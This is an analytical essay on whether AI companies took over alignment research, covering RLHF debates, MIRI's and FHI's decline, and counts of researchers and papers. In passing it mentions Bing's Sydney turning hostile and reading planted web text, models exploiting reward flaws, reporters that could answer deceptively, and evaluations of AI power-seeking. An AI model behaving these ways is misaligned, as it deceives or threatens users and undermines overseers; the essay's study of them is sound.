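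Christiano and commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* discussed two comparisons that might show how much RLHF had improved OpenAI's models. The first was between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two similar models that OpenAI had sold. Only the newer one, text-davinci-003, used full RLHF, and Christiano had seen tests that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter disagreed, having found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better.

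The two models are a poor test. OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the answers that people rated most highly, so human feedback had shaped both models. The company may also have changed other things between the two releases, such as the training data.

The other comparison was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which became hostile and erratic soon after its launch in early 2023. Microsoft apparently hadn't used RLHF, and Habryka thought this showed that a chatbot without it wasn't commercially viable. One commenter answered that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. It repeated itself a lot, unlike text-davinci-002 or LaMDA, which Google had also trained without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text online for it to find.

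Another commenter suggested that RLHF might improve a model's good answers only a little but do much more to prevent terrible ones. This would explain why Christiano saw small differences on ordinary tasks while Habryka saw a large one in public use. It would also make RLHF commercially important, because a large company can't easily sell a chatbot that occasionally threatens its customers.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than it first seemed. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI was between $200 billion and $500 billion a year, so an extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that. Christiano was happy to accept that.

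| Estimate | By how much it brought powerful AI forward |
|---|---|
| Christiano, on his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 | A few days |
| Christiano, on an extra 2% to 5% of AI investment | One to two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year |
| Christiano, on the release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks |
| Habryka, on the release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

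All of these are guesses, and they measure different things, since ChatGPT's whole effect is larger than the part due to RLHF. Ngo's essay gives no estimate in weeks or dollars, because he doesn't trust anyone, including himself, to evaluate this kind of counterfactual, but he calls ChatGPT's launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI.

### What the work was for

Christiano argues that the effect was small, but he has other defences too. He thinks researchers had to build the simple method before they could work on its failures, because few people will try to fix hypothetical problems in a system nobody has built. Debate and recursive reward modelling also use the same techniques as RLHF. He also thinks it would be unwise to delay AI by refusing to make it do what people want, which he compares to opposing improvements to the tax code so that voters will hate taxes more.

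He nevertheless rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. He also made two concessions that help Ngo's side:

- He had expected experiments with debate and similar methods to become interesting on fairly small models. He was wrong by a factor of about 100, so researchers could perhaps have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF.
- He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was their role in training language models in the first place, more than their work on RLHF.

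The researcher who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team gave a more scientific defence of studying RLHF in the comments under Ngo's essay. If a team tests debate without first testing ordinary human feedback, and the model improves, nobody can tell whether the debate helped or whether the improvement came entirely from people's ratings. This is a good reason to study RLHF first, but a weaker reason to turn it into a product.

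The same researcher argued that many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults, so almost any progress on alignment will make the products sell better. He thought some things had gone well. For example, AI systems capable of doing a lot of damage mostly choose not to. Ngo replied that this was mostly luck. But the researcher admitted that people with no special interest in safety could often do the alignment work that goes into products. He also admitted that he published less of his research than before, partly because it involved Anthropic's private training methods.

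A commenter brought up OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and a severe critic of the companies, had praised for measuring how the method breaks down when a model optimises too hard for the reward. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

The companies also did alignment research with no obvious use in a product. Ngo praises the early work of Chris Olah's interpretability group at Anthropic and thinks the company's research on whether language models know what they know was scientifically interesting. An OpenAI researcher who had stayed out of WebGPT studied how models exploit flaws in their rewards, and is still confident that this research didn't advance capabilities. Ngo believes such research is a small part of the total but gives no count.

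In the same discussion, a co-author of *Safetywashing* described how the paper measured whether AI models that are more capable in general also score better on safety tests. The correlation was high for about half of the tests, including tests of how well models match human preferences. A company could therefore improve its scores on these tests simply by building a more capable model, and report the result as progress on safety. This is good evidence that the line between safety research and capabilities research is blurred, but it can't show which kind a particular team was doing.

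### Would others have done the same work?

The harm Ngo describes depends on whether the same methods would have appeared at about the same time without alignment researchers. Christiano thinks RLHF was certain to come. He thinks Schulman, a reinforcement learning expert whose team built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good. Other researchers had also trained agents on human ratings well before 2017.

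Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an example, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened if Christiano had argued against the work. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no connection to Christiano's circle, and he knew of no other lab besides Anthropic that had built its own RLHF system. Ngo makes a similar point about the three chatbots of 2022. Researchers justified their work by saying that someone else would do it anyway, but that person was most likely another alignment researcher making the same excuse.

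Suppose three teams could each build a chatbot in the same year, and outsiders would need two more years. If one team stops, the chatbot still arrives that year, so each team can truthfully say that its own work makes no difference. But if all three stop, the chatbot arrives two years later. Christiano's estimate of a few days is for one person, so it could be right even if the alignment researchers as a group had a much larger effect.

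Several kinds of evidence would help to settle the question:

- **A controlled experiment.** Researchers could train copies of one base model, some by imitation alone and some with RLHF, with equal effort on each. Ordinary and hostile users could then try them without knowing which was which. This would measure how much RLHF adds to a product.
- **The dates of independent projects.** If a lab with no staff from these teams was already developing RLHF before ChatGPT, the method was probably coming anyway. LaMDA is weak evidence for this, since Google had a conversational model by early 2022 but trained it another way.
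- **Company records from 2018 to 2020.** These could show whether safety arguments changed decisions about GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gopher, or only made people feel better about decisions that their companies would have made regardless.

On the existing evidence, RLHF would probably have reached chatbots fairly soon without Christiano, because the basic idea was old and the commercial reward was large. It is harder to judge whether language models would have grown as they did without safety researchers. DeepMind had the money and the researchers but showed little interest until Irving joined. GPT-3 might have changed DeepMind's mind in 2020 anyway, but Amodei had led much of the work on GPT-3, also partly in the name of safety.

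Ngo's claim about the meaning of alignment holds whether or not other people would have built the same chatbots in the same year. The people who did build them included alignment researchers, and their papers described the work as alignment.

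## The case that MIRI and FHI declined for reasons of their own

MIRI and FHI were still growing in the late 2010s, after DeepMind and OpenAI had begun to hire safety researchers. FHI peaked at around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

Most of MIRI's and FHI's troubles had causes other than recruitment by AI companies. MIRI pursued research that it expected most outsiders to find impractical, kept the results private, and announced in December 2020 that its main project had largely failed. FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. On this view, the companies' teams became the best known in the field partly because their main rivals had declined.

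### MIRI's machine learning agenda

For a while MIRI worked on much the same subject as the companies. In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that three researchers, half of its team, would spend most of their time for at least a year on aligning advanced machine learning systems. Jessica Taylor led the programme and published an agenda with three colleagues that July. One of its problems was what kind of objective would discourage a system from causing side effects. Amodei and colleagues had listed the same problem a month earlier, and MIRI explained how the two agendas fitted together. In August MIRI (2016) announced two more research hires and hoped to recruit the next ones for machine learning.

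However, MIRI's leaders had doubts about the whole approach. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, from later that year, describes a disagreement with Open Philanthropy, whose advisers had commented on MIRI's papers. MIRI was fairly pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new methods that had a better theoretical basis than existing machine learning. It thought that people could align only a small fraction of the possible smarter-than-human systems, and that an extra researcher could do the most good by helping to ensure that the first ones built were among them. On this view, there was little reason to spend years improving existing methods.

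MIRI later called 2017 a "big transitional year", in which it took on projects that needed much more programming. In November 2018, Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that the institute's research consisted of agent foundations and these new projects, and that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks".

This explanation depends partly on why Taylor's programme ended. If MIRI's leaders dropped it because they preferred other work, MIRI chose to leave the area that later dominated the field. If it ended because its few researchers left, the case is weaker, since something else had drawn them away. But MIRI could probably have paid for replacements. According to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), that year's appeal passed its final target and collected all $300,000 of the available matching money.

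### Research in private

With the new projects, MIRI tried to replace the foundations of machine learning. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to reduce errors, and the resulting networks are hard for people to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method that people could understand and align from the start. Its researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic, and MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer. Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be able to do tasks such as sorting cat pictures any time soon.

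He wanted "deconfusion" from them, which roughly means learning to think about a subject without talking nonsense. At ten, he had wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 had been just as confused. Later mathematicians worked out better concepts, so he could learn them by 20. He thought words like "optimization" were as poorly understood as "infinity" had been in 1700.

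Soares also announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it made a specific decision to release them. He gave several reasons:

- MIRI was in a hurry. Explaining half-formed ideas takes a lot of time, and few people outside the institute wanted them.
- Nobody can easily predict what else a new idea will be good for. Interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to keep track of rounding errors, doesn't make computers any faster, so it would be safe to publish. Probability theory, on the other hand, was central to the development of machine learning. An insight into alignment might turn out to be like either of them.
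- Researchers who worried about helping capabilities held back from whole areas of thought. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room.

Richard Ngo later said the companies had sped up AI in the name of alignment, which is close to the danger Soares described. MIRI took that danger seriously enough to stop publishing most of its research.

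Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract and judge new researchers. MIRI would also get less outside criticism, give donors less information to evaluate it by, and do less to help other people's research. He thought MIRI could accept these drawbacks because money was less of a constraint than it had been.

The effect on donors is the easiest to check. MIRI's 2018 fundraiser began four days after the announcement and raised $946,981 from 345 donors, passing its first target of $500,000 but not its second of $1.2 million (MIRI, 2018). A year earlier it had passed all its targets. This fits Soares's prediction, but 2017 had been an unusually good year, and a single comparison can't show whether the weaker result came from the announcement or from a return to normal. Large grants kept MIRI's spending rising in any case.

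### "Largely failed"

In 2018 Soares wrote of the new projects that "none of us expect this research to die soon". A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* said more mildly that there had been less concrete progress than expected.

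Some of the project's staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the project or looked for something new. MIRI had planned to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021, but it couldn't say what its next strategy would be.

Donors didn't force this decision. MIRI received roughly $6.4 million in 2020. Over two-thirds of that, $4.38 million, came from Open Philanthropy, which had also funded OpenAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and others gave about $1.1 million. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, but *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), a short version of the announcement, called the funding situation "good", and MIRI didn't hold its usual winter fundraiser.

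The companies did influence the decision in one way that didn't involve hiring. Soares said MIRI gave up partly because it was moving too slowly, considering how soon AGI might arrive. Two years earlier he had written that the speed of machine learning progress alarmed many of his colleagues. Much of that progress came from DeepMind, OpenAI and Google. A slow project that looks reasonable when AGI is 40 years away may look hopeless when it is 15 years away, so the companies' success on capabilities made MIRI's research plan less attractive.

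The same reasoning led MIRI to turn to communications and policy, including work towards international cooperation to halt AI progress. Malo Bourgon, the former chief operating officer who became chief executive in late 2023, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Malo, 2024) that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The turn to policy reversed MIRI's position of 2018, when Soares said that its only aim was research and that plenty of other people were doing outreach. One commenter on the update asked how confident MIRI was that an organisation built for foundational research could make a difference in policy.

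### FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy

FHI had money it couldn't spend. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant came from what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but Sandberg writes that FHI never used a large part of it. The faculty had too little administrative capacity to process the hiring, and then it froze hiring altogether. Getting one small grant into FHI's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it, took reading and writing 308 emails. An FHI administrator made that amount of work a unit called "the Oxford".

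The closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) says the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring "starting in 2020". Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that the university occasionally relaxed it after negotiations. At the end of 2021, FHI still couldn't raise money, and it couldn't share its finances with a reviewer who was advising donors on AI safety organisations. The reviewer didn't know the exact reason for the ban.

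FHI's largest team left in 2021. Allan Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, the study of how institutions should manage AI. The programme became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, to escape the faculty's restrictions, according to Sandberg. Dafoe was also taking a job at DeepMind, so the restrictions weren't the only reason. The departure made FHI much smaller, but FHI lost few alignment researchers because the team worked mainly on policy.

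In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In his resignation letter to Nick Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's ideas but said that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

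The university suspended Bostrom in 2023 while it investigated a racist email he had written in 1996 and his apology. It cleared him that August, concluding that he wasn't a racist and that his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom said the university had told him that the email played no part in the closure. The email can't explain the freeze, which came more than two years before the email became public.

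Oxford has said very little about why it closed FHI. In a statement, the university said that it regularly considers the best structures for research, had decided to close FHI, and recognised the institute's contribution. Bostrom said he was told that the university didn't have the capacity to manage FHI. The faculty's chair declined to comment to Ough, so most of the story comes from former FHI staff who felt that the faculty had treated them badly.

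Some of those people also blame FHI, and their criticism is more credible because they are criticizing their own side. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Sandberg thinks FHI put too little effort into university politics, made serious mistakes in communicating with the rest of Oxford, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar institute that did more conventional academic work, survived in the same faculty.

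FHI could also have left. Its senior staff discussed splitting from the university, joining one of its colleges or moving to the Faculty of Physics, but they valued their connection with Oxford. Dafoe's team did leave, and by the end of 2021 it had about $3.5 million, enough for two or three years. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

### Which came first

| Year | MIRI | FHI |
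|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95 million spent; three technical researchers by the end of the year | About £400,000 from its main funder |
| 2016 | About six researchers | Founding year of its AI strategy centre |
| 2019 | About $6 million spent | Around 40 staff, close to the peak |
| 2020 | Slightly over $7.4 million spent; an expected research team of about 20 | Freeze on hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | Budget of $6–7.5 million | Departure of the governance team |
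| 2022 | No figure | Staff numbers back to their 2017 level by June |
| 2024 | Turn to policy and communications | Closure |

Most of the known departures at each institute came after its setback. MIRI's staff left when it gave up the project they had worked on. Sandberg says the freeze led FHI to lose its lead researchers and most promising juniors.

Jan Leike is an exception. He spent time at FHI, and by November 2017 he was the lead author of DeepMind's gridworlds paper, three years before the freeze. But FHI kept growing after he left, and it expected people to leave. Its contracts lasted two or three years, and Sandberg guesses that it offered extensions to only about 30% of the people it hired. He says FHI deliberately took up neglected subjects, showed that progress was possible, and let others take over. By that standard, the growth of alignment research elsewhere was partly a success.

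The order of events doesn't rule out the companies' influence. A researcher whose contract ended in 2010 had almost nowhere else to work on AI risk, while one whose contract ended in 2021 could apply to DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. The freeze may have pushed people out, but the companies made it easier for them to leave and harder for FHI to rehire them.

The claim that the institutes declined for reasons of their own fits MIRI better than FHI. MIRI could hire whomever it liked, but its leaders lost confidence in their main research. FHI's researchers still believed in their work, and the institute had plenty of money but was not free to spend it. Its decline depended on its host as well as its own behaviour.

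### Whom the institutes could have hired

MIRI probably had enough money to compete for some of the researchers who went to the companies. In 2020 it spent around $370,000 for each member of the research team it expected to have, although that also covered administration, offices and moving staff during the pandemic. But MIRI would have had little work for them. Until about 2018 it only knew how to use an unusual kind of mathematician. Afterwards it wanted engineers too, but Soares wrote that people who weren't excited by its earlier theories of logical uncertainty and decision-making probably wouldn't like the new work either. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and John Schulman wanted to run experiments on neural networks, which MIRI's leaders thought would be too opaque to align.

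MIRI's leaders admired some of the companies' researchers. Soares called Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, a top-tier researcher who was working directly on the core problem. MIRI also employed Evan Hubinger, who spent part of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for aligning AI built with machine learning. So MIRI wasn't closed to people interested in machine learning, but it didn't build a team around them after 2016.

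FHI had broader interests and did attract such people. Besides Leike, it employed Owain Evans, who worked with two of its junior researchers on a widely used test of whether language models give truthful answers. Keeping them was harder. Oxford's rules made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy, or anyone without a conventional academic background, and new staff had to fit the university's pay scale. *The misfit prodigy* reports that FHI lost at least one recruit because the faculty was slow.

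The most telling case is a successful project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, which FHI's Jan Kulveit led early in the pandemic. A donor offered money to extend it to the whole world, but the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to pay outside software engineers. Experiments on large language models also need many software engineers, so FHI would have struggled to do them at Oxford even if the faculty had never frozen its hiring.

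### What MIRI's secrecy hid

From 2018 MIRI's publications give a poor picture of what its staff were doing. MIRI itself warned in 2020 that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". The public work it found most interesting that year was mathematical:

- Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and the world.
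- Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism covers reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered.

Someone who read only these papers would have thought MIRI was still a small mathematics group, but its largest effort was the private software project.

MIRI delayed publishing even some of its results on older questions. Soares wrote in 2018 that he had solved the original version of a problem from the 2014 agenda called "tiling agents", which concerns how an agent can trust the successors it builds. He said a paper would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually", explaining that he wasn't putting much time into writing papers.

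This affects any comparison between MIRI and the companies. If a team of 20 publishes only the work of five, counting papers makes it look a quarter of its real size. Counting researchers avoids this, so the results of the two methods should differ most for MIRI between 2018 and 2020.

The private work probably didn't include a result that would have changed the field, since the people who knew it best gave up on it. But Soares couldn't tell whether the theory or MIRI's execution was at fault, and because the work was private, researchers elsewhere couldn't examine it to help him find out.

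## How much moved: counting people and papers

MIRI and FHI had about five full-time technical researchers between them in 2014. Thomas and Eli (2022) estimated in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly 85 to 90 alignment and technical staff. If all five of the 2014 researchers had taken company jobs, they would have made up about 6% of that total.

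The institutes hired more people after 2014, and some of these hires could also have moved to companies. But MIRI expected a research team of only about 20 in 2020, and it had 11 research staff in 2022. There were never enough institute researchers to fill the companies' teams, so the shift cannot be explained only by people changing employers. A few people who moved could still have had a large influence if they started or led those teams.

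### The authors of three company papers

One way to check is to take a few well-known company papers and find out where their authors had worked. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, DeepMind's 2018 paper proposing recursive reward modelling, and Anthropic's first alignment paper, from 2021, cover the three companies and together have 29 different authors.

The best public record of these careers is AI Watch, Rice's website tracking who has worked where in AI safety. It gives few dates for people with several jobs, so the order of those jobs is usually unclear. The table below therefore uses a rule that favours the institutes. An author counts under "institute" if Rice lists any post at an independent institute, however brief and whenever it was. Other authors count under another AI company if Rice lists a post at one, and otherwise under a university. Grantmakers such as Open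 Philanthropy don't count as institutes.

| Paper | Authors | Institute | Another AI company | University | No other post listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (2017) | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward modelling (2018) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's first alignment paper (2021) | 22 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| All three, counting each person once | 29 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 16 |

Even with this generous rule, only five of the 29 authors had a link to an institute: Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, David Krueger, Benjamin Mann and Jack Clark. Mann and Clark had also worked at OpenAI, and Clark's institute was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy think tank. A stricter rule would count only people who went straight from a job at an institute to the company. Leike is the only one of the five who clearly qualifies, because Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing his PhD.

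The Anthropic paper mostly reflects researchers moving between companies. At least nine of its 22 authors had worked at OpenAI. The true number is higher, because the 13 authors with no other post listed include Jared Kaplan, who worked on OpenAI's scaling laws.

The 16 blanks are the main weakness of the table. One of them is Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, so no safety team recruited him. Probably few of the others came from MIRI or FHI, because Rice set out to track that community and would probably have noticed. But the data have obvious flaws. When Rice last updated the site in June 2024, Leike's entry still stopped at DeepMind, although he had spent three years at OpenAI. Chris Olah's entry omits Anthropic, and Beth Barnes appears twice, once as Elizabeth. Of the 9,061 positions on the site, 1,109 have no start date and 6,172 have no end date, in many cases perhaps because the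 person still holds the job.

Three papers are also a small sample. Nisan Stiennon, lead author on OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries, is listed on the site under both MIRI and CHAI, so a longer list of papers would include a few more people with institute connections.

### People who did move

The results are similar across the whole of AI Watch. Rice lists 199 people with posts at two or more organisations. Ten of them have a post at MIRI or FHI and another at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic: Christiano, Leike, Mann, Victoria Krakovna, Miles Brundage, Ryan Carey, Girish Sastry, Jeremy Schlatter, Helen Toner and Nick Bostrom. Toner sat on OpenAI's board, and Bostrom ran FHI throughout the period, so neither counts as a researcher who changed jobs.

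Leike's career comes closest to the usual story of a researcher moving from an institute to a company. Fortune (2025) reported that after the Australian National University he spent time at FHI, then worked at DeepMind, moved to OpenAI in 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2024. Because he led OpenAI's alignment work, this one person from an institute had a large effect on what the company's researchers did.

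Christiano changed both his employer and his research subject. Richard Ngo's essay *What just happened?* describes him doing significant alignment research by 2013 and writing several papers on agent foundations. By 2017 he was training agents on human ratings. He had left the mathematical work behind, but a count of people alone would still record alignment research as having moved with him.

Other moves need less explanation:

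- Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Rice also lists her at MIRI. By 2018 she was at DeepMind, where she announced the safety blog under the name Vika.
- Evan Hubinger left MIRI for Anthropic around the start of 2023. He isn't among the 199 people, which is another sign of how much Rice's list misses.
- Mrinank Sharma worked at FHI and later at Anthropic, which he left in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026).
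- Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor and member of CHAI, joined Google DeepMind some time after she and her co-authors wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023).

Brundage and Allan Dafoe often come up in accounts of the institutes' losses, but they worked on policy, so counting them as alignment researchers would make the move look larger than it was. Brundage went from FHI to OpenAI, where he was working on the AGI Readiness team when he left in October 2024. Dafoe, who started FHI's governance programme, left for DeepMind in 2021.

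Some people also held two posts at once. Gillian Hadfield, whom Rice lists at CHAI, was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. A table with one employer per person has to count her under either CHAI or OpenAI.

### Where DeepMind found its recruits

Ngo recalls that when he arrived at DeepMind in 2018, the safety team was unusual there in taking AGI seriously and had trouble hiring as a result. He says it mainly took on people without traditional machine learning backgrounds. He also recalls that Legg's other group, the "AGI team", consisted mostly of research engineers because too few research scientists wanted to focus on AGI.

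This fits the little that is known about the authors. Leike, Tom Everitt and Laurent Orseau were not typical recruits for a deep learning company. Everitt, a co-author of the 2018 paper, came from the Australian National University, as Leike had. Orseau, who co-wrote *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had worked at AgroParisTech and at INRA, the French agricultural research institute.

Ngo is one person recalling one team, and doesn't say how many recruits had been at an institute. MIRI and FHI had few technical staff, though a team that couldn't easily hire from machine learning might have been especially keen on their people. The recruits Ngo describes could just as easily have been mathematicians or philosophers who had never worked on AI.

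DeepMind's interest in the problem didn't depend on these recruits either. According to Ngo, Legg was already giving talks about the risks of AGI before he founded the company. DeepMind later hired people to work on the problem.

### The move out of companies

Some researchers also left AI companies, mostly for new organisations. The best-known case is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano started after leaving OpenAI. Thomas and Eli date its start to April 2021 and say it had three researchers in 2022.

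ARC's main project was a problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose researchers have trained an AI to predict what will happen in the world and to act on its predictions. They want a second model, a "reporter", to report what the first one believes. The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions that people have already answered. But the reporter could do well on those questions by predicting what a person would answer, and its answers would then be false whenever the person was mistaken. This problem can be studied without a company's newest model, and Christiano evidently preferred to work on it outside a company.

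Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, ran a different project at ARC, which tested whether language models could gain power if they tried, so that a company would know when a larger model might be dangerous. This work depends on access to the newest models. In a 2023 survey of the field, Gavin estimated that ARC had 13 full-time-equivalent staff working on such evaluations. The team became a separate nonprofit called METR, which had 31 people according to a public head count from September 2025.

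Several others left company jobs for nonprofits or governments:

- Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT at OpenAI, joined ARC.
- Daniel Ziegler, the lead author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on language models and human preferences, joined Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems.
- Geoffrey Irving went from DeepMind to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Krueger had been a research director at the government's Foundation Model Task Force, from which the institute grew, in 2023.

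Ryan Carey may have moved back from a company to an older institute. Rice lists him at OpenAI, MIRI and FHI but doesn't give the order.

The researchers whose departures from AI companies were most visible often joined another AI company. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls the founding of Anthropic, which it dates to between December 2020 and February 2021, the most dominant personnel event in the development of leading AI models. It also describes Leike's 2024 move as part of a pattern of OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers going to Anthropic. The pattern holds for some senior people but, as Hilton pointed out, not for OpenAI's main alignment team at the time of the split. The move from OpenAI to Anthropic added a new company to the field but did not increase the number of researchers working at companies.

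### Counting papers

Papers might seem easier to count than people, who are hard to track. In December 2020, Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* presented a list of research on the safety of transformative AI. They tried to find every formal paper from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations that worked at least partly on the subject. Of these, only DeepMind and OpenAI were companies that built leading models, and the others included MIRI, FHI and CHAI. The search found about 360 items, including work on policy and forecasting.

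Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was written for other researchers, said something substantive about safety, and was motivated by concerns about transformative AI. They left out papers that would probably have existed without those concerns, because otherwise they would have had to include every paper on topics such as images that fool a classifier. They admitted that judging motives is subjective.

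This rule matters for the dispute about what companies call alignment. OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries could qualify because Christiano's team wanted to learn how to supervise AI. The same experiment wouldn't qualify if a product team had run it to sell a better summariser. A critic like Ngo and a defender of the companies could therefore read the same papers and reach different totals.

Riedel and Deibel credited an organisation if an author listed it as an affiliation or thanked it for funding, and they split the credit for joint papers. The 2017 paper on human preferences would count as half a paper for OpenAI and half for DeepMind.

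The count depends on which organisations are on the list. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came from four organisations, so an equal split gives OpenAI a quarter of the credit. But OpenAI was the only one of the four on Riedel and Deibel's list, so judging by affiliations alone, it would get credit for the whole paper.

Their totals for technical papers were surprising:

| Technical safety papers | 2019 | 2020 |
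|---|---|---|
| From the 17 safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| From all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| From all other sources (by subtraction) | 19 | 32 |

Output from the safety organisations fell by almost a third in a year when the field was thought to be growing. It fell at all four of the largest contributors, CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI. Two of these are institutes and two are companies, so the drop doesn't look like a shift from one type of organisation to the other.

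Riedel and Deibel considered several explanations and found none convincing. The pandemic might have reduced the number of conference papers, but the number on policy and forecasting went up. Riedel and Deibel may have missed recent work, because organisations are slow to report it and review articles can't include papers that come out later, but that should have affected policy papers as well. Researchers may also have turned to blog posts. With these included, the count rose from 125 in 2019 to 161 in 2020, though they had collected blog posts haphazardly.

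They had planned to track each organisation's output over time, but the unexplained drop put them off. Instead, they published each organisation's total for the whole period, which can't show whether or when the companies overtook the institutes. This was probably the right decision, because the numbers for 2020 were the least reliable and mattered most.

Dates caused another problem. Riedel and Deibel dated a paper by its first appearance online, then changed the date if a journal or conference published it. A paper on decision theory available online since 2017 therefore moved to 2020. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by then, and apart from some blog posts, all of its 2020 entries in the database were papers that its researchers had finished years earlier and that had been redated in this way.

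The sources might also favour charities. One was an annual review of alignment research, covering 2016 to 2020, that a writer called Larks produced to help donors choose organisations. Riedel and Deibel had the same aim. Companies don't need donations, so reviewers with this aim have less reason to look for their papers.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts papers on generative AI from selected universities and AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies produced 37% of the papers on safety and reliability (255 of 693), but only 29% of all the papers in the sample (1,272 of 4,412). Safety and reliability is a much wider category than alignment, though the companies' papers in it were concentrated in alignment and testing. The count leaves out independent nonprofits such as MIRI, so it doesn't show whether companies replaced them.

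### Counting researchers

The team sizes in Thomas and Eli's 2022 table add up to between about 230 and 265 people. Roughly 35% of them, or 85 to 90 people, worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. These companies had the three largest teams, with about 35 people at Anthropic, 30 at OpenAI and 20 to 25 at DeepMind. CHAI, FHI and Conjecture, a London start-up, came next with about 20 each.

These numbers are uncertain. Thomas and Eli put a question mark after Anthropic's figure, which covers technical staff in general. Their OpenAI figure is identical to the one Hilton published the same year, so it may not be independent. They also said they knew little about academic alignment research and left the sizes of some university groups blank. Filling in those blanks would lower the companies' share.

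The September 2025 head count covers many more organisations and gives a different answer. It estimates that about 620 FTEs were working on technical AI safety, about twice the 300 that the same analyst estimated for 2022. Among the companies that build leading models, it counts 40 at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, a total of 90, or 15% of the field. It counts 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute, more than at any of these companies.

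The companies' share is less than half as large in the 2025 list as in the one from three years earlier. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because the 2025 list includes many university labs and training programmes that Thomas and Eli left out. OpenAI's team is also half the size in the later list, which might reflect the end of Superalignment or a narrower definition.

The 2025 head count can't be used to trace the shift from 2014 either, because it assumes that every organisation has always been its present size. On that assumption, DeepMind would have had 30 safety researchers from 2010, six years before its first notable safety paper. In 2014 it would have had 30 of the world's 56 technical safety researchers (54%), and in 2016 DeepMind and OpenAI together would have had 45 of 108 (42%). Taken literally, these numbers would mean that alignment research moved out of companies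 for a decade. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation had grown steadily since its founding, which is more plausible but still a guess.

Readers of the 2025 head count raised other objections:

- **The sizes are guesses.** The analyst looked at team pages, LinkedIn and publications and then chose a number. A researcher at CHAI said that it had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30.
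- **The list misses people.** It covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. Many academics work on the same problems without using that label, and several Chinese groups are absent.
- **It counts one group twice.** Apart Research, which runs research competitions, appears once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A corrected version puts the total at 604, which still gives the companies 15%.

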